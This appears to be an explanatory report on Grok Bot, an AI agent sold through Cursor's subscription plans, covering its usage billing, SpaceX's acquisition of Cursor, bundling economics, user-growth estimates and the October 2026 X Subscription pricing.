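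The owner of a self-serve team cannot turn Grok Bot off. Only Enterprise customers can, according to xAI's *Teams and enterprises*, a guide for administrators last updated on 12 November. Teams can also share a Bot in Slack, where colleagues without a seat can use it unless an administrator turns off this access. The Bot's replies to them count against the team's usage.

### One week in dollars

This example shows how the rules work together for a Cursor Pro subscriber. All amounts except the token prices are assumptions. The weekly usage is worth $200, as the forum user estimated, and the subscriber has $30 in referral credits. The Bots do the same amount of work every day, all on Grok 4.6 at the standard price.

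| One day's work | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 40 million | $0.50 | $20 |
| New text read | 7 million | $2 | $14 |
| Text written | 1 million | $6 | $6 |
| Total | 48 million | | $40 |

The weekly usage covers five days. The last two days cost another $80, and what the subscriber pays depends on the on-demand setting.

| On-demand setting | Taken from credits | Charged to the subscriber | When the Bots stop |
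|---|---|---|---|
| On, no limit | $30 | $50 | They don't |
| On, $20 monthly limit | $30 | $20 | Early on day 7 |
| On, $0 limit | $30 | $0 | During day 6 |

With the $0 limit, the subscriber's bill stays at $20 for the month, but the Bots still use up the credits. Without credits, the Bots would stop at the end of day 5. With the $20 limit, a job already running could push the charge slightly over the limit.

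If the subscriber sets no limit and works like this for four weeks, the credits reduce the extra charges only in the first week. Those charges are $50 that week and $80 in each of the other three, or $290 in total. Adding the subscription brings the total to $310. Ultra costs $200 and, on the rough estimate above, would have covered all of the work.

The choice of model can change the result a great deal. Cursor's price list for its own models includes versions at exactly twice the rates used here. If Grok Bot used one of those for every task and billed at that version's rates, each day would cost $80 and the weekly allowance would last two and a half days. The overflow would rise from $80 to $360, four and a half times as much, because the price per token would double while the allowance stayed the same.

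### What Cursor has changed since

By 12 November, according to xAI, the Cursor dashboard split usage by product, so customers could see how much came from Grok Bot. This was one of the changes they had asked for. At launch, one Ultra buyer quoted by Kharisma found that the app showed 48% used while the dashboard showed no usage.

Grok Bot has no spending limit of its own. The launch documentation said there was none "yet", and three months later the only limits still covered the whole account. A customer who wants to pay for extra coding but not extra Grok Bot work therefore has to watch the weekly meter.

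Cursor has not announced the warning customers requested. Its help page, revised after The X Subscription came out, does not mention any alert or confirmation before on-demand usage begins. According to the page, Cursor also does not refund on-demand usage that Grok Bot has already consumed.

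## How did SpaceX and Cursor come to share a product?

Grok Bot shares its name with SpaceX's chatbot but runs on Cursor's accounts and payment system, so customers take billing complaints to Cursor. This arrangement came out of a partnership that began in April 2026, when SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing power and got the right to buy the company for $60 billion. The two companies were still separate when they launched Grok Bot on 11 August, and SpaceX completed the purchase three days later.

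### The April agreement

SpaceX acquired Grok by buying its maker, xAI. The merger took effect on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing. The deal also gave SpaceX the social network X, which xAI had bought in March 2025.

Eleven weeks after the merger, on 21 April, SpaceX announced a deal with Cursor. SpaceX could buy the company for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to Futurum's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both*. Cursor had reportedly been hours from closing a $2 billion funding round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

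The deal consisted of two contracts. In the compute agreement, SpaceX promised Cursor time on its clusters of GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. The companies would also work together to improve existing models, including Grok, and might develop new ones. The option agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor at a fixed price.

SpaceX would owe the $10 billion only if it gave up the option, or if it seriously breached the agreement and Cursor ended it. The sum consisted of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred service fees. Buying Cursor would cost SpaceX $50 billion more than giving up the option.

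If SpaceX bought Cursor after going public, it would pay in shares. The number of shares would depend on their average price over the seven trading days before completion, so if the price fell before then, SpaceX would have to issue more shares to give Cursor's owners the same value.

### What each company lacked

Cursor needed more computing power to train its models. It had released Composer, its first coding model able to work as an agent, less than six months before the deal, and each later version had used more computing power and performed better. In its April statement, Cursor wrote that it wanted to go much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". The partnership let it train models on Colossus, xAI's group of data centres in Memphis, Tennessee.

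Cursor also depended on its competitors. Many of its customers used it with models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which sold the rival coding tools Claude Code and Codex (Associated Press, 2026). A strong model of its own would let Cursor pay those companies less.

SpaceX had computing power to spare. Its two main AI sites, Colossus and Colossus II, together ran on about a gigawatt of power. In May, it agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic, including about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. SpaceX told investors that it would still have enough capacity for its own models.

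It had much less success getting people to use those models. The investor Tunguz looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. xAI's models processed nearly 6 trillion tokens a week there in late 2025, but only 0.6 trillion by April 2026. This suggests that developers with a free choice of model were choosing others, though OpenRouter's figures leave out people who used Grok directly, so they don't measure its total use.

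Musk had acknowledged that Grok was "currently behind in coding", according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX partners with Cursor to expand AI coding efforts*. SpaceX had already hired some of Cursor's former engineering leaders to help with its products.

One of SpaceX's main stated reasons for the deal was that Cursor could supply data to help train a coding model. Programmers using Cursor give instructions, correct the result and try again, and Cursor can learn from the whole exchange. Code is also easier to check than most writing, since a program can run it and test whether it works. Another main reason was that SpaceX could offer its AI through software people already used every day, as it later did with Grok Bot.

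Not everyone thought the deal was worth $60 billion. In *SpaceX x Cursor*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, Granda (2026) called it an admission that xAI was behind and warned investors about how much money xAI kept absorbing. Given Musk's own comment, that criticism is fair about xAI's models, but SpaceX was also buying a fast-growing business of a kind xAI had not built.

### Cursor's business before the sale

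Cursor's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) reached about $4 billion by early June 2026. This was roughly double February's figure, according to The Next Web's *Cursor is building a Claude Cowork rival*. Cursor had reported $1 billion in annual recurring revenue and more than 300 employees when it raised money at a $29.3 billion valuation, before the SpaceX deal.

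The June figure is uncertain. ABI Research also gave $4 billion, but IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026), published on 17 June, put annualised revenue near $2.6 billion. IDC may have used an older number, since Cursor would have passed $2.6 billion in the spring if it grew from $2 billion to $4 billion between February and June. SpaceX paid 15 times annualised revenue if the higher figure is right, and 23 times if the lower one is.

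Cursor was probably losing money on its service. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* estimated its gross margin at about minus 20%, meaning it spent around $1.20 to provide the service for every dollar of revenue. At $4 billion of annual revenue, it would lose $800 million a year before costs such as research and marketing. Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of its financial year, according to SpaceX's filing (Fortune, 2026), so it could cover such losses for a while. Faster growth would have used up the money sooner, unless Cursor found a cheaper way to run its models.

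Cursor's customers were valuable to a company that wanted to sell AI to businesses. Futurum wrote in April that more than half of the Fortune 500 used Cursor. By July, The Next Web put the share at nearly two-thirds and the number of users at a million. These figures show that Cursor had already passed the purchasing and security checks at many large firms. They are a poor guide to how many employees had a paid seat, because a company presumably counts even if only one of its teams uses the tool.

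SpaceX's AI unit had "limited business adoption" and had gone through a series of job cuts and restructurings, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). A Grok agent for office work would have started with few business customers if SpaceX had launched it alone.

### From option to purchase

SpaceX's shares began trading on Friday 12 June. The company had 30 days from the listing to use its option, according to ABI Research, but decided by the following Tuesday. Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised Cursor, confirmed the date in *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026).

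The agreement of 16 June was binding, although completion still depended on regulators. According to the filing, a SpaceX subsidiary called X67 would merge into Cursor, which would survive as a company wholly owned by SpaceX (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). This meant little disruption for subscribers, because the company that had sold them their plans would still exist and could keep charging them under the same contracts.

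The companies began working together before the acquisition was complete. In its statement that day, SpaceX said it had been training a model with Cursor "for the past few months", as The National (2026) reported. They could do this because their compute agreement did not depend on SpaceX buying Cursor.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Cursor's shareholders received about 389.29 million SpaceX shares, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. At a purchase price of $60 billion, that works out to about $154 a share, compared with the $135 at which SpaceX had expected to list. Based on the share counts in SpaceX's listing documents, Cursor's shareholders received about 3% of SpaceX.

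Cursor told customers in its announcement that access to SpaceX's GPUs would let it offer "more capable models at lower cost", but it didn't promise cheaper subscriptions. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reported that Cursor had kept its name and announced no change of leadership. Cursor was also still buying companies, and had announced its purchase of Firetiger the day before.

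Some customers had reason to worry about the new owner, because they had chosen Cursor for its range of models from several companies and SpaceX had an interest in moving them to Grok. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that a choice of models "remains central to the product", but The Next Web noted that no contract would require SpaceX to keep offering that choice. In Grok Bot, at least, some tasks have continued to run on Anthropic's models.

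### Grok 4.5, the first joint model

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, five weeks before Grok Bot. Reuters reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) that the company had trained the model on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 processors. Cursor wrote in *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* ("Grok 4.5 introduced") that it had contributed trillions of tokens of data from programmers working with its agents.

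The training data also included research papers and other non-programming material. The companies then gave the model hard, realistic problems and rewarded it for solving them, to teach it to investigate, recover from mistakes and check its results. Cursor described the model as the first it had built for work beyond software engineering, such as finance and legal work. An agent such as Grok Bot needs these abilities because much of its work doesn't involve code.

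Cursor, which was advertising its own model, also claimed that Grok 4.5 solved multistep tasks in under half as many steps as comparable models. Because an agent rereads the record of its work at every step, halving the steps could cut the total reading to about a quarter.

The model was also cheap per token. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave its price as $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, compared with $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A job in which an agent reads 5 million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $10.60 at Grok's prices and $27.50 at Anthropic's, before any discounts for reused text. Outside developers paid these prices, so they don't show what it cost SpaceXAI to run the model, but they help explain why Cursor wanted an alternative to Anthropic.

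Grok 4.5 was weaker than the best available models. SpaceXAI compared it favourably with some OpenAI and Anthropic models on speed, price and performance, but not with their largest and latest ones. Musk called it roughly comparable to Opus 4.7, the version before Opus 4.8. The Information, a technology news site, considered SpaceX late to the market for such models.

Cursor added Grok 4.5 to its individual and team plans on the day of release and doubled the included usage for the first week. It was thus selling a SpaceXAI model through its subscriptions a month before it added Grok Bot to them. Grok 4.5's successor, Grok 4.6, came out on 12 August, the day after Grok Bot launched.

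### Did Grok Bot begin at Cursor?

The press and SpaceXAI gave different accounts of where Grok Bot came from. In July, The Information cited two people familiar with the project in reporting that Cursor was developing a general-purpose agent to compete with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The two people said work had begun after Cursor started renting computing power from SpaceX's AI unit in April.

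The agent was codenamed "Sand". Cursor designed it to answer emails, work on spreadsheets and organise documents, and began testing it internally in late June, according to The Next Web's account of the report. It would be Cursor's first product for ordinary office workers.

In August, a few days before the launch, The Information reported that Sand could be named Grok Bot. Cursor had told staff at a meeting that it would probably phase out its own brand for new products in the coming months. It had no immediate plans to rename existing products, such as its coding assistant.

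When it launched Grok Bot, SpaceXAI mentioned neither Sand nor Cursor's role in developing the product. "We built Grok Bot as an internal prototype," SpaceXAI wrote, adding that it had quickly become popular with employees. It included stories from staff who had used Bots for sales campaigns, office operations and fixing bugs.

Both accounts could be true. Cursor could have built the prototype and shared it with SpaceXAI, whose employees then found uses for it. The word "we" in the launch post could also refer to both companies, since they were about to merge.

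The evidence suggests that the work began at Cursor. The Information's sources knew the product's name before it was public, which makes their account of its origin more believable. When Grok Bot launched, The Next Web (TNW) noted that it did the kind of work TNW had described in its July article about Sand. When SpaceX completed the purchase, Cursor wrote that it had gone from finishing lines of code to "building AI teammates that you can give real work to". SpaceXAI had used almost the same words for Grok Bot three days earlier.

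None of this is confirmation, because neither company used the name Sand in those statements. It is also unclear how much SpaceXAI's engineers contributed before the launch. Even if Cursor did most of the work on the app, SpaceXAI supplied computing power and helped train the models.

### What Grok Bot borrowed from Cursor

SpaceXAI put its name on Grok Bot, but a new customer dealt with Cursor at almost every step. On launch day, the download links on SpaceXAI's website led to files on Cursor's servers. The website offered two plans, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium, and sent large companies that wanted to talk to a salesperson to Cursor's contact form. Apple's App Store listed Anysphere as the iPhone app's developer.

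After installing the app, customers chose "Sign in" and logged in to Cursor in a browser, according to SpaceXAI's *Troubleshooting*. A company that had set up Cursor to accept employees' work logins could use the same setup for Grok Bot, so trying it took much less preparation than buying an agent from an unfamiliar supplier.

Grok Bot also inherited Cursor's privacy settings, as Constellation Research noted at launch. Some Cursor accounts use an older setting, Legacy Privacy Mode, which does not allow the storage Grok Bot needs. To use Grok Bot, the owners of these accounts have to change the setting or ask an administrator to do so.

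Grok Bot also relied on Cursor for customer support. Cursor's *Get help* gave customers a Cursor email address for both technical support and billing. SpaceXAI sends users who want to check for outages to Cursor's status page, where Grok Bot has its own row. Grok Bot can also install plug-ins from Cursor's marketplace, which connect it to other companies' software.

The companies used these systems instead of building new ones for Grok Bot, which probably saved a good deal of time. If work on Sand did start in April, the product launched publicly within four months.

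### Why it was easy to add to more plans

A subscription service has to track who its customers are, what they have paid for and how much they have used. Cursor's accounts already did this for its coding tool. When someone signed in to Grok Bot, Cursor could look up their plan, give them the matching weekly usage and bill anything beyond that to their saved payment method.

Adding Grok Bot to a cheaper Cursor plan was therefore a small technical job. Cursor had to decide how much weekly usage to include and give the plan's subscribers access. They already had accounts and Cursor could already bill them, so they didn't have to buy anything or enter a card number. This helps explain how Cursor could add Pro+ and Teams Standard ten days after the launch, and Pro about a week later. Running costs could still rise, however, because every new user could send work to the models.

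SuperGrok plans were harder to include because their subscribers paid through a different account. Cursor first solved this by giving a free Ultra plan to each SuperGrok Heavy subscriber who linked the two accounts. An early version of Cursor's help page described it as an Ultra subscription "created at $0", which lasted as long as the customer kept paying for SuperGrok Heavy. So in the first days after launch, the $300 SuperGrok Heavy plan included a Cursor plan that cost $200 on its own.

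The free Ultra plan made sense for a small group of customers paying $300, but it would have been a strange offer for cheaper Grok plans, since someone paying $30 for SuperGrok would have received a $200 coding plan. Linking could also cancel an existing Cursor Pro or Pro+ subscription, probably because an account could hold only one individual plan at a time and the free Ultra plan replaced the old one.

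On 21 August, the day SuperGrok Plus was added to the list, Cursor replaced the free plan with a Grok Bot allowance, as Tech Dev Notes recorded. Cursor could then vary the allowance by Grok plan. When basic SuperGrok was added later that month, its subscribers could get a small allowance without a free coding plan.

The completed purchase may have made these changes easier to agree on. While the companies were separate, SpaceXAI collected the money for SuperGrok Heavy but Cursor provided the free Ultra plan, so they presumably needed a way to share the cost. After 14 August, SpaceX owned both sets of subscriptions, and all the additions to the list of plans came after that date. Shared ownership wasn't essential, though, since the launch offer had already covered plans from both companies.

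Grok subscribers still have more to do than Cursor subscribers. They need a Cursor account linked to the right Grok account, and Cursor's *Link SuperGrok for Grok Bot* includes advice for people who are still stuck on the plan screen after linking. In the forum thread *Grok Bot Windows*, a customer paying $30 a month could not get the product to work. Cursor's support employee first had to ask where the customer had bought the plan, because Cursor didn't sell one at that price.

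## Why include Grok Bot in existing plans, and did it win users?

In its announcements, SpaceXAI gave no business reason for putting Grok Bot in cheaper plans. The most likely reason is that Cursor's subscribers were a large group of potential users who already had the right accounts. Grok Bot gained users quickly. The company counted more than 400,000 weekly users within a month of the launch, and 800,000 paying users in early October. It is unclear how much of that growth came from the lower prices, because new apps, free offers and better models arrived in the same few weeks.

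### What the company said

Musk came closest to explaining the timing. Just after the launch, he wrote on X that SpaceXAI would widen the test once it had fixed basic problems from early testing and released Grok 4.6, according to 龙's article on a Chinese financial news site, *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI*. One early problem was that the sign-up system did not recognise a SuperGrok Heavy subscription, according to a complaint from the subscriber. Grok 4.6 came out the next day, and the first expansion followed nine days later.

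That explains why SpaceXAI started with a small group, but not why it later chose a $20 plan, since it could have let more people in at the original price. SpaceXAI gave no reason in its launch post for starting with the most expensive plans, though a high price keeps a test small and tends to attract heavy users.

When SpaceXAI first included Grok Bot in cheaper plans on 21 August, its announcement attributed the move to early users' surprise at how easy it was to start. It didn't mention price or competitors. The announcement listed nine example jobs, including chasing refunds, booking work orders and sitting in on meetings. Only the website builder was close to programming, although three of the five eligible plans were Cursor plans. SpaceXAI evidently hoped to reach people who didn't write code.

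On an earnings call a week before the launch, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said she looked forward to "a combined sales capability" with Cursor, according to the transcript published by SpaceX (2026). This is the closest thing to a stated motive for selling AI products through Cursor, but Shotwell was talking about the merger in general and didn't name Grok Bot. Musk declined to answer a question about joint products because regulators had not yet cleared the purchase.

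### What analysts inferred

TNW described Grok Bot as Musk's response to falling behind in agents. SpaceXAI had released its first coding agent only in May, and Grok Bot entered a market that already had Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work. According to 龙's summary, Bloomberg took a similar view and added that the AI unit had been trying to persuade banks and other businesses to adopt Grok.

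A latecomer has a good reason to bundle. Someone who already pays for one agent may not pay for a second just to compare them, but might try one included in a plan they already have. The $120 launch price doesn't fit this motive, since a company in a hurry to catch up would not normally start that high. The price makes more sense if SpaceXAI always meant the expensive phase to be short, as Musk's post suggests.

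Constellation Research saw Grok Bot as part of a push for business customers, citing how much executives had talked about them on the earnings call. The transcript only weakly supports this view, because most of that talk was about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The "large enterprise sales team" Musk described was also for selling Starlink. On AI, Shotwell reported only that businesses liked Grok 4.5 and that token use had tripled after its release. The company's later actions are better evidence of the push, especially the release for large companies in early September.

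Cursor's reach best explains the choice of plans, because its subscribers, including staff at many large companies, could start using Grok Bot without buying anything. These subscribers were mostly programmers, but the heaviest use of Grok Bot was outside engineering. Programmers could still bring it into a company, because a user who has built a good Bot can give a colleague a copy as a template. A programmer might set one up and pass it to someone in sales, for example.

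### How $20 compared with rivals' prices

Grok Bot cost $20 a month, about as much as a standard subscription from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In early September, Hall described the price as "comparable to other starter AI subscription services". ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro had each cost $20 in 2025, and Google AI Pro had cost $19.99, so if Hall was right, standard prices had barely changed in a year.

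OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had also started their agents on expensive plans. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, to people paying $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro. Six months later, it included Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, in its $20 plan. Google offered its browser agent, Project Mariner, on a plan that cost about $250. Anthropic opened Claude Cowork in January 2026 to subscribers paying at least $100 and added its $20 plan within a week. SpaceXAI took a little over two weeks to go from $200 to $20 for individuals, which was quick but not unusual.

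Plans at the same price can still allow very different amounts of work. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent, it allowed 40 requests a month on the $20 plan and 400 on the $200 plan. Without such numbers for Grok Bot, a buyer choosing between $20 agents in September could compare the prices but not how long each would work before it stopped.

The company published a cost comparison for one kind of job, customer support. SpaceXSI (2026) wrote that AI support tools usually charge $1 to $4 for each problem they resolve, while its own support team had cut the cost to between $0.20 and $0.30 with Grok Bot. This was the company's best result, on its own products, after it had adjusted the setup. It also isn't clear whether the $0.20 to $0.30 is what a customer would pay or what the work cost the company.

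### Why a bundle can earn more

*Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly*, by William Adams and Janet Yellen (1976), showed that a company can earn more by selling two products together than by selling them separately when customers disagree about which is more valuable.

In an invented example with two customers, a developer would pay up to $18 a month for Cursor and $4 for Grok Bot, while a manager would pay up to $4 for Cursor and $18 for Grok Bot. If the seller charges $18 for each product, the developer buys only Cursor, the manager buys only Grok Bot, and the seller takes in $36 a month. Both customers value the pair at $22, so if the seller offers only the pair at that price, both buy it and the seller takes in $44.

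The bundle also raises the number of Grok Bot users from one to two. Suppose each Grok Bot user costs the seller c dollars a month, and Cursor costs nothing to provide. Monthly profit in dollars is then 36 − c from separate sales and 44 − 2c from the bundle. The bundle brings in $8 more revenue but costs c dollars more to provide, so it is more profitable only when c is below 8.

Adams and Yellen also considered sellers who offer a bundle alongside a single product. In this example, the seller could charge just under $18 for Cursor alone and $22 for both products. The developer would buy Cursor, the manager would buy the bundle, and profit would be about 40 − c.

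| Monthly cost of each Grok Bot user (c) | Profit if sold separately | Profit from the bundle only | Profit from Cursor alone or the bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $36 | $44 | $40 |
| $4 | $32 | $36 | $36 |
| $6 | $30 | $32 | $34 |
| $8 | $28 | $28 | $32 |
| $12 | $24 | $20 | $28 |

If Grok Bot costs more than $4 per user to provide, the seller does best by letting the developer buy Cursor without it, because the developer would pay only $4 for it. Cursor's plans gave programmers much the same choice until late August, when Pro began to include Grok Bot. By the example's logic, including it made sense only if a typical programmer's Bots cost less to run than the programmer would have paid for them, or if the company was willing to lose money to gain users.

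Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson (1999), in *Bundling Information Goods*, studied sellers of digital products, which cost almost nothing to copy. A customer who cares little for one product in a large bundle probably likes another, so customers differ less in how much they value the whole bundle than in how much they value each product. The seller can then set one price that most of them will accept, even if they don't have opposite tastes.

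The effect appears even with two products. Suppose 100 people each value Cursor at between $0 and $20, with every amount equally likely, and value Grok Bot the same way but independently. If the products are sold separately, revenue is highest when each is priced at $10. Half of the people buy each product, bringing in $1,000 in total. The best price for the pair is about $16.33, which about 67 people will pay, bringing in roughly $1,089.

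The gain is small and depends on copies being nearly free. The bundle gives Grok Bot to about 17 more people, and if each costs a little over $5 to serve, that cancels out the extra $89. Bakos and Brynjolfsson's argument therefore suits a product such as a news archive better than an agent, which uses computing power for every job.

### What the example leaves out

The most important difference is that the developer in the example pays $4 more for the bundle, while the real Cursor Pro plan stayed at $20. The extra money had to come from elsewhere, such as new subscribers, fewer cancellations or on-demand usage.

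In another invented case, 30 of 100 Cursor Pro subscribers start using Grok Bot, and each costs the company $8 a month to serve. That adds $240 to its monthly costs and nothing to its revenue. A new subscriber who joins for Grok Bot pays $20 a month and also costs $8, leaving $12, so the company needs 20 new subscribers to cover the added cost.

Subscribers who never open Grok Bot help the seller because they add no model costs. If the developer in the first example pays $22 for the pair but uses only Cursor, the bundle's profit is 44 − c, which is more than separate sales would earn, whatever the value of c. Gyms can sell more memberships than they have room for in the same way. This works only while people will pay for something they might use, and someone who is sure they will never use Grok Bot would pay nothing extra for it.

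The example also assumes that every user costs the same to serve. In reality, the manager who would pay the most for Grok Bot probably has the most work for it, and so costs the most to serve. The weekly usage limit caps that cost, but a tighter limit also makes Grok Bot worth less to the manager, who would pay $18 for enough use to get the job done.

Finally, the two hypothetical customers can't buy from a rival. A real manager could buy a $20 plan from Anthropic or OpenAI, and would not pay $22 for Grok Bot and Cursor if a rival offered a similar agent for less. When sellers compete, a bundle may do more to keep customers from leaving than to raise what they pay.

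### How many people used it?

SpaceXAI's earliest claims were vague. On 3 September, it announced that thousands of organisations had adopted Grok Bot since the launch, and said its examples came from "the [millions] of bots created in the past few weeks". The square brackets are in the published text and may mark a placeholder for a checked number.

Even if the word was right, the number of users is still unclear. One account can hold 50 Bots, so 40,000 full accounts would be enough for two million Bots. People can also create Bots during a free trial and never return to them. "Thousands of organisations" is also vague, because a firm with two employees on a Teams plan presumably counts as one. If all of the organisations were already Cursor customers, they would have made up about 4% of its business customers if there were 2,000 of them, and about 18% if there were 9,000.

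SpaceXAI named three customers: Legora, which makes AI software for lawyers; Supermicro, which makes servers; and ServiceTitan, which sells software to plumbers, electricians and similar trades. This shows that established companies were willing to be associated with the product. It is weaker evidence of demand at the new prices, because SpaceXAI didn't say how many employees used the product or what the companies paid. Supermicro also isn't an ordinary customer, because it has supplied servers for the Colossus data centre.

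The first user count came from a company presentation in London. Grok Bot had gained more than 400,000 weekly users within a month of its launch, according to *بعد شهر من إطلاقه.. وكيل الذكاء الاصطناعي «جروك بوت» يتجاوز 400 ألف* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم. On 20 October, Shotwell told analysts that it had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, double the September figure, according to Osmonbekov's *Grok Bot is growing fast* (2026). Shotwell added that businesses were the fastest-growing group.

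A programmer who has subscribed to Cursor for years and gives a Bot one job in a week presumably counts as a "paid" weekly user, but hasn't paid anything for Grok Bot. Still, it is unlikely that four in five of Cursor's million or so users gave a Bot work every week, so many of the 800,000 probably came from Grok plans or were new customers.

Outside estimates also show fast growth. 凤凰网's *连续16天增长创纪录* (2026) cited estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb and other sources that put daily users at under 100,000 in early September, about 155,000 on 20 September and more than 600,000 on 26 October. 东方财富网's *Grok Bot用户连续16天增长！马斯克强调增长速度前所未见* (2026) gave the same first and last figures, but both articles were repeating estimates reported elsewhere, so their agreement doesn't make the figures more reliable.

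The daily and weekly numbers are compatible. With 155,000 people a day and 400,000 a week, the average user would open Grok Bot between two and three days a week, which is plausible for a work tool. But 凤凰网's article wrongly describes the growth after 20 September as nearly a tripling in under a month, when its own figures show almost a fourfold rise over five weeks. The estimates are good enough to show that use grew, but not exactly how fast.

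Growth in customer support requests is weaker evidence. SpaceXSI reported a 175% increase in support tickets for a team formed by merging its own support staff with Cursor's, so part of the increase may come from combining two sets of customers.

Revenue doesn't show whether Grok Bot won users either. SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter, but *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth to computing leases, the Cursor purchase and Grok together. If 800,000 people had each paid $20 a month for the whole quarter, they would have contributed $48 million, less than 1% of the total. Grok Bot's sales could have doubled or halved without visibly changing that total.

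Musk told analysts that Grok Bot had the fastest growth of any product he had ever seen. Other new agents grew quickly too. Meta's Muse, launched on 8 September, had attracted 10 million users by the company's October earnings call, according to Osmonbekov. That figure isn't directly comparable with Grok Bot's because it isn't limited to paying or weekly users.

### Did the lower prices bring them in?

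The timing only weakly supports the idea that the price cuts caused the growth. Grok Bot became available for $20 in late August, but about 90% of the estimated increase in daily users between early September and 26 October came after 20 September. The longest run of daily growth, 16 days, began around mid-October, after the entry price for new customers had risen. By then they were buying The X Subscription, and the cheapest version with Grok Bot cost $30, according to 凤凰网.

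The price cuts may still have had an effect. People may take weeks to notice that their plan includes a new product, find a use for it and tell colleagues. Growth at $30 may also have depended on users who had joined at $20. But several other changes could have produced the same pattern.

| Period in 2026 | Price or plan change | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 11–31 August | Entry price falls from $120 to $20 | Launch publicity, Grok 4.6, free trials |
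| September | No new list price | Android and iPad apps, two free weeks for large companies |
| October | The X Subscription replaces the older plans for new customers | Access to more outside models |

Publicity alone brought in some of the early users. 龙 reported that posts on X about the launch had more than nine million views. A new product also usually gains users in its first weeks, whatever its price. The new apps and the free weeks for large companies probably added more in September. The London figure includes people who started during those free weeks and doesn't separate them from paying users.

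The product also changed in October. Constantin (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, that Musk had announced Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. Someone who signed up the following week might have joined for those models and cared little about the price.

Musk's comments on the earnings call are some evidence that novelty wasn't the only reason for growth. He told analysts that people were using Grok Bot more each week, whereas people who are just trying out a new app tend to use it less over time. But average use per person can also rise because light users quit and heavy users stay, even if nobody uses it more than before.

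The staggered expansion would allow a better test. For about a week in late August, Cursor Pro+ included Grok Bot and Cursor Pro did not. SpaceX could compare new subscriptions and cancellations on the two plans during that week, then check whether Pro changed in the same way once it also included Grok Bot. Launch publicity and new models would have affected both plans, so a difference between them would more likely come from the change in access. To separate the effect of a $20 price from that of getting Grok Bot at no extra charge, SpaceX would also have to count first-time Cursor subscribers separately from people who already had a plan.

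## What did The X Subscription change in October 2026?

On 12 October 2026, SpaceXSI introduced The X Subscription, a single plan for Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X. The cheapest version with Grok Bot costs $30 a month. Existing subscribers could keep their plans, including the $20 Cursor Pro plan. New customers could no longer buy that plan, so the $20 price lasted about six and a half weeks for them.

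### Which versions include Grok Bot?

SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) lists five versions. Grok Bot comes with the top three.

| Version | Price per month | Grok Bot | AI usage compared with Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No | Limited |
| Plus | $8 | No | 1 |
| Premium | $30 | Yes | 4 times |
| Super | $100 | Yes | 15 times |
| Ultra | $200 | Yes | 50 times |

A year paid in advance costs the same as ten monthly payments, so Premium comes to $25 a month, compared with $16 for Cursor Pro.

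Plus mainly suits people who want X's paid features. It costs $8, the same price that Tech.co's *Elon Musk Hikes X Premium+ Plan Following Grok 3 Release* gave for X Premium, and includes a checkmark, creator tools and fewer adverts. It also includes some use of Grok and Cursor, but subscribers can run only the group's own models, with fast mode off and effort fixed at medium. The cheapest paid access to Cursor therefore fell from $20 to $8, except in India, where Cursor already sold a cheaper plan. The cheapest access to Grok Bot rose from $20 to $30.

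Cursor Pro is closed to new buyers. Cursor's *Pricing and plans* lists it as a legacy plan, and legacy plans "aren't available to new customers". Cursor's *Pricing* listed only the five new versions on both 17 October and 25 November. Subscribers keep a legacy plan only until they switch or cancel, so someone who cancels Pro probably can't buy it again.

The new range also has a bigger gap in the middle. Customers who needed more than the smallest plan with Grok Bot could previously pay $60 for Cursor Pro+, but the next plan above Premium now costs $100. The most expensive plan is now Ultra at $200, whereas SuperGrok Heavy cost $300.

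### Is $30 really a saving on $90?

SpaceXSI advertises Premium as combining the benefits of SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+, which it says were "previously $90/month combined". That total is correct, because Amplifying, a site that profiles AI tools, listed SuperGrok at $30 and X Premium+ at $40 in July, and Cursor Pro cost $20.

However, the comparison applies only to someone who would have bought all three plans, and that person would have paid for some features more than once. By October, all three gave the same level of access to Grok Bot, and their allowances did not add together. SuperGrok and X Premium+ also both included Grok Build, the group's coding tool.

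For everyone else, the change in price depends on which products they want.

| What a new customer wants | Cheapest older plans | Premium | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+ | $90 | $30 | $60 less |
| SuperGrok and Cursor Pro | $50 | $30 | $20 less |
| X Premium+ | $40 | $30 | $10 less |
| SuperGrok | $30 | $30 | None |
| Cursor and Grok Bot | $20 | $30 | $10 more |

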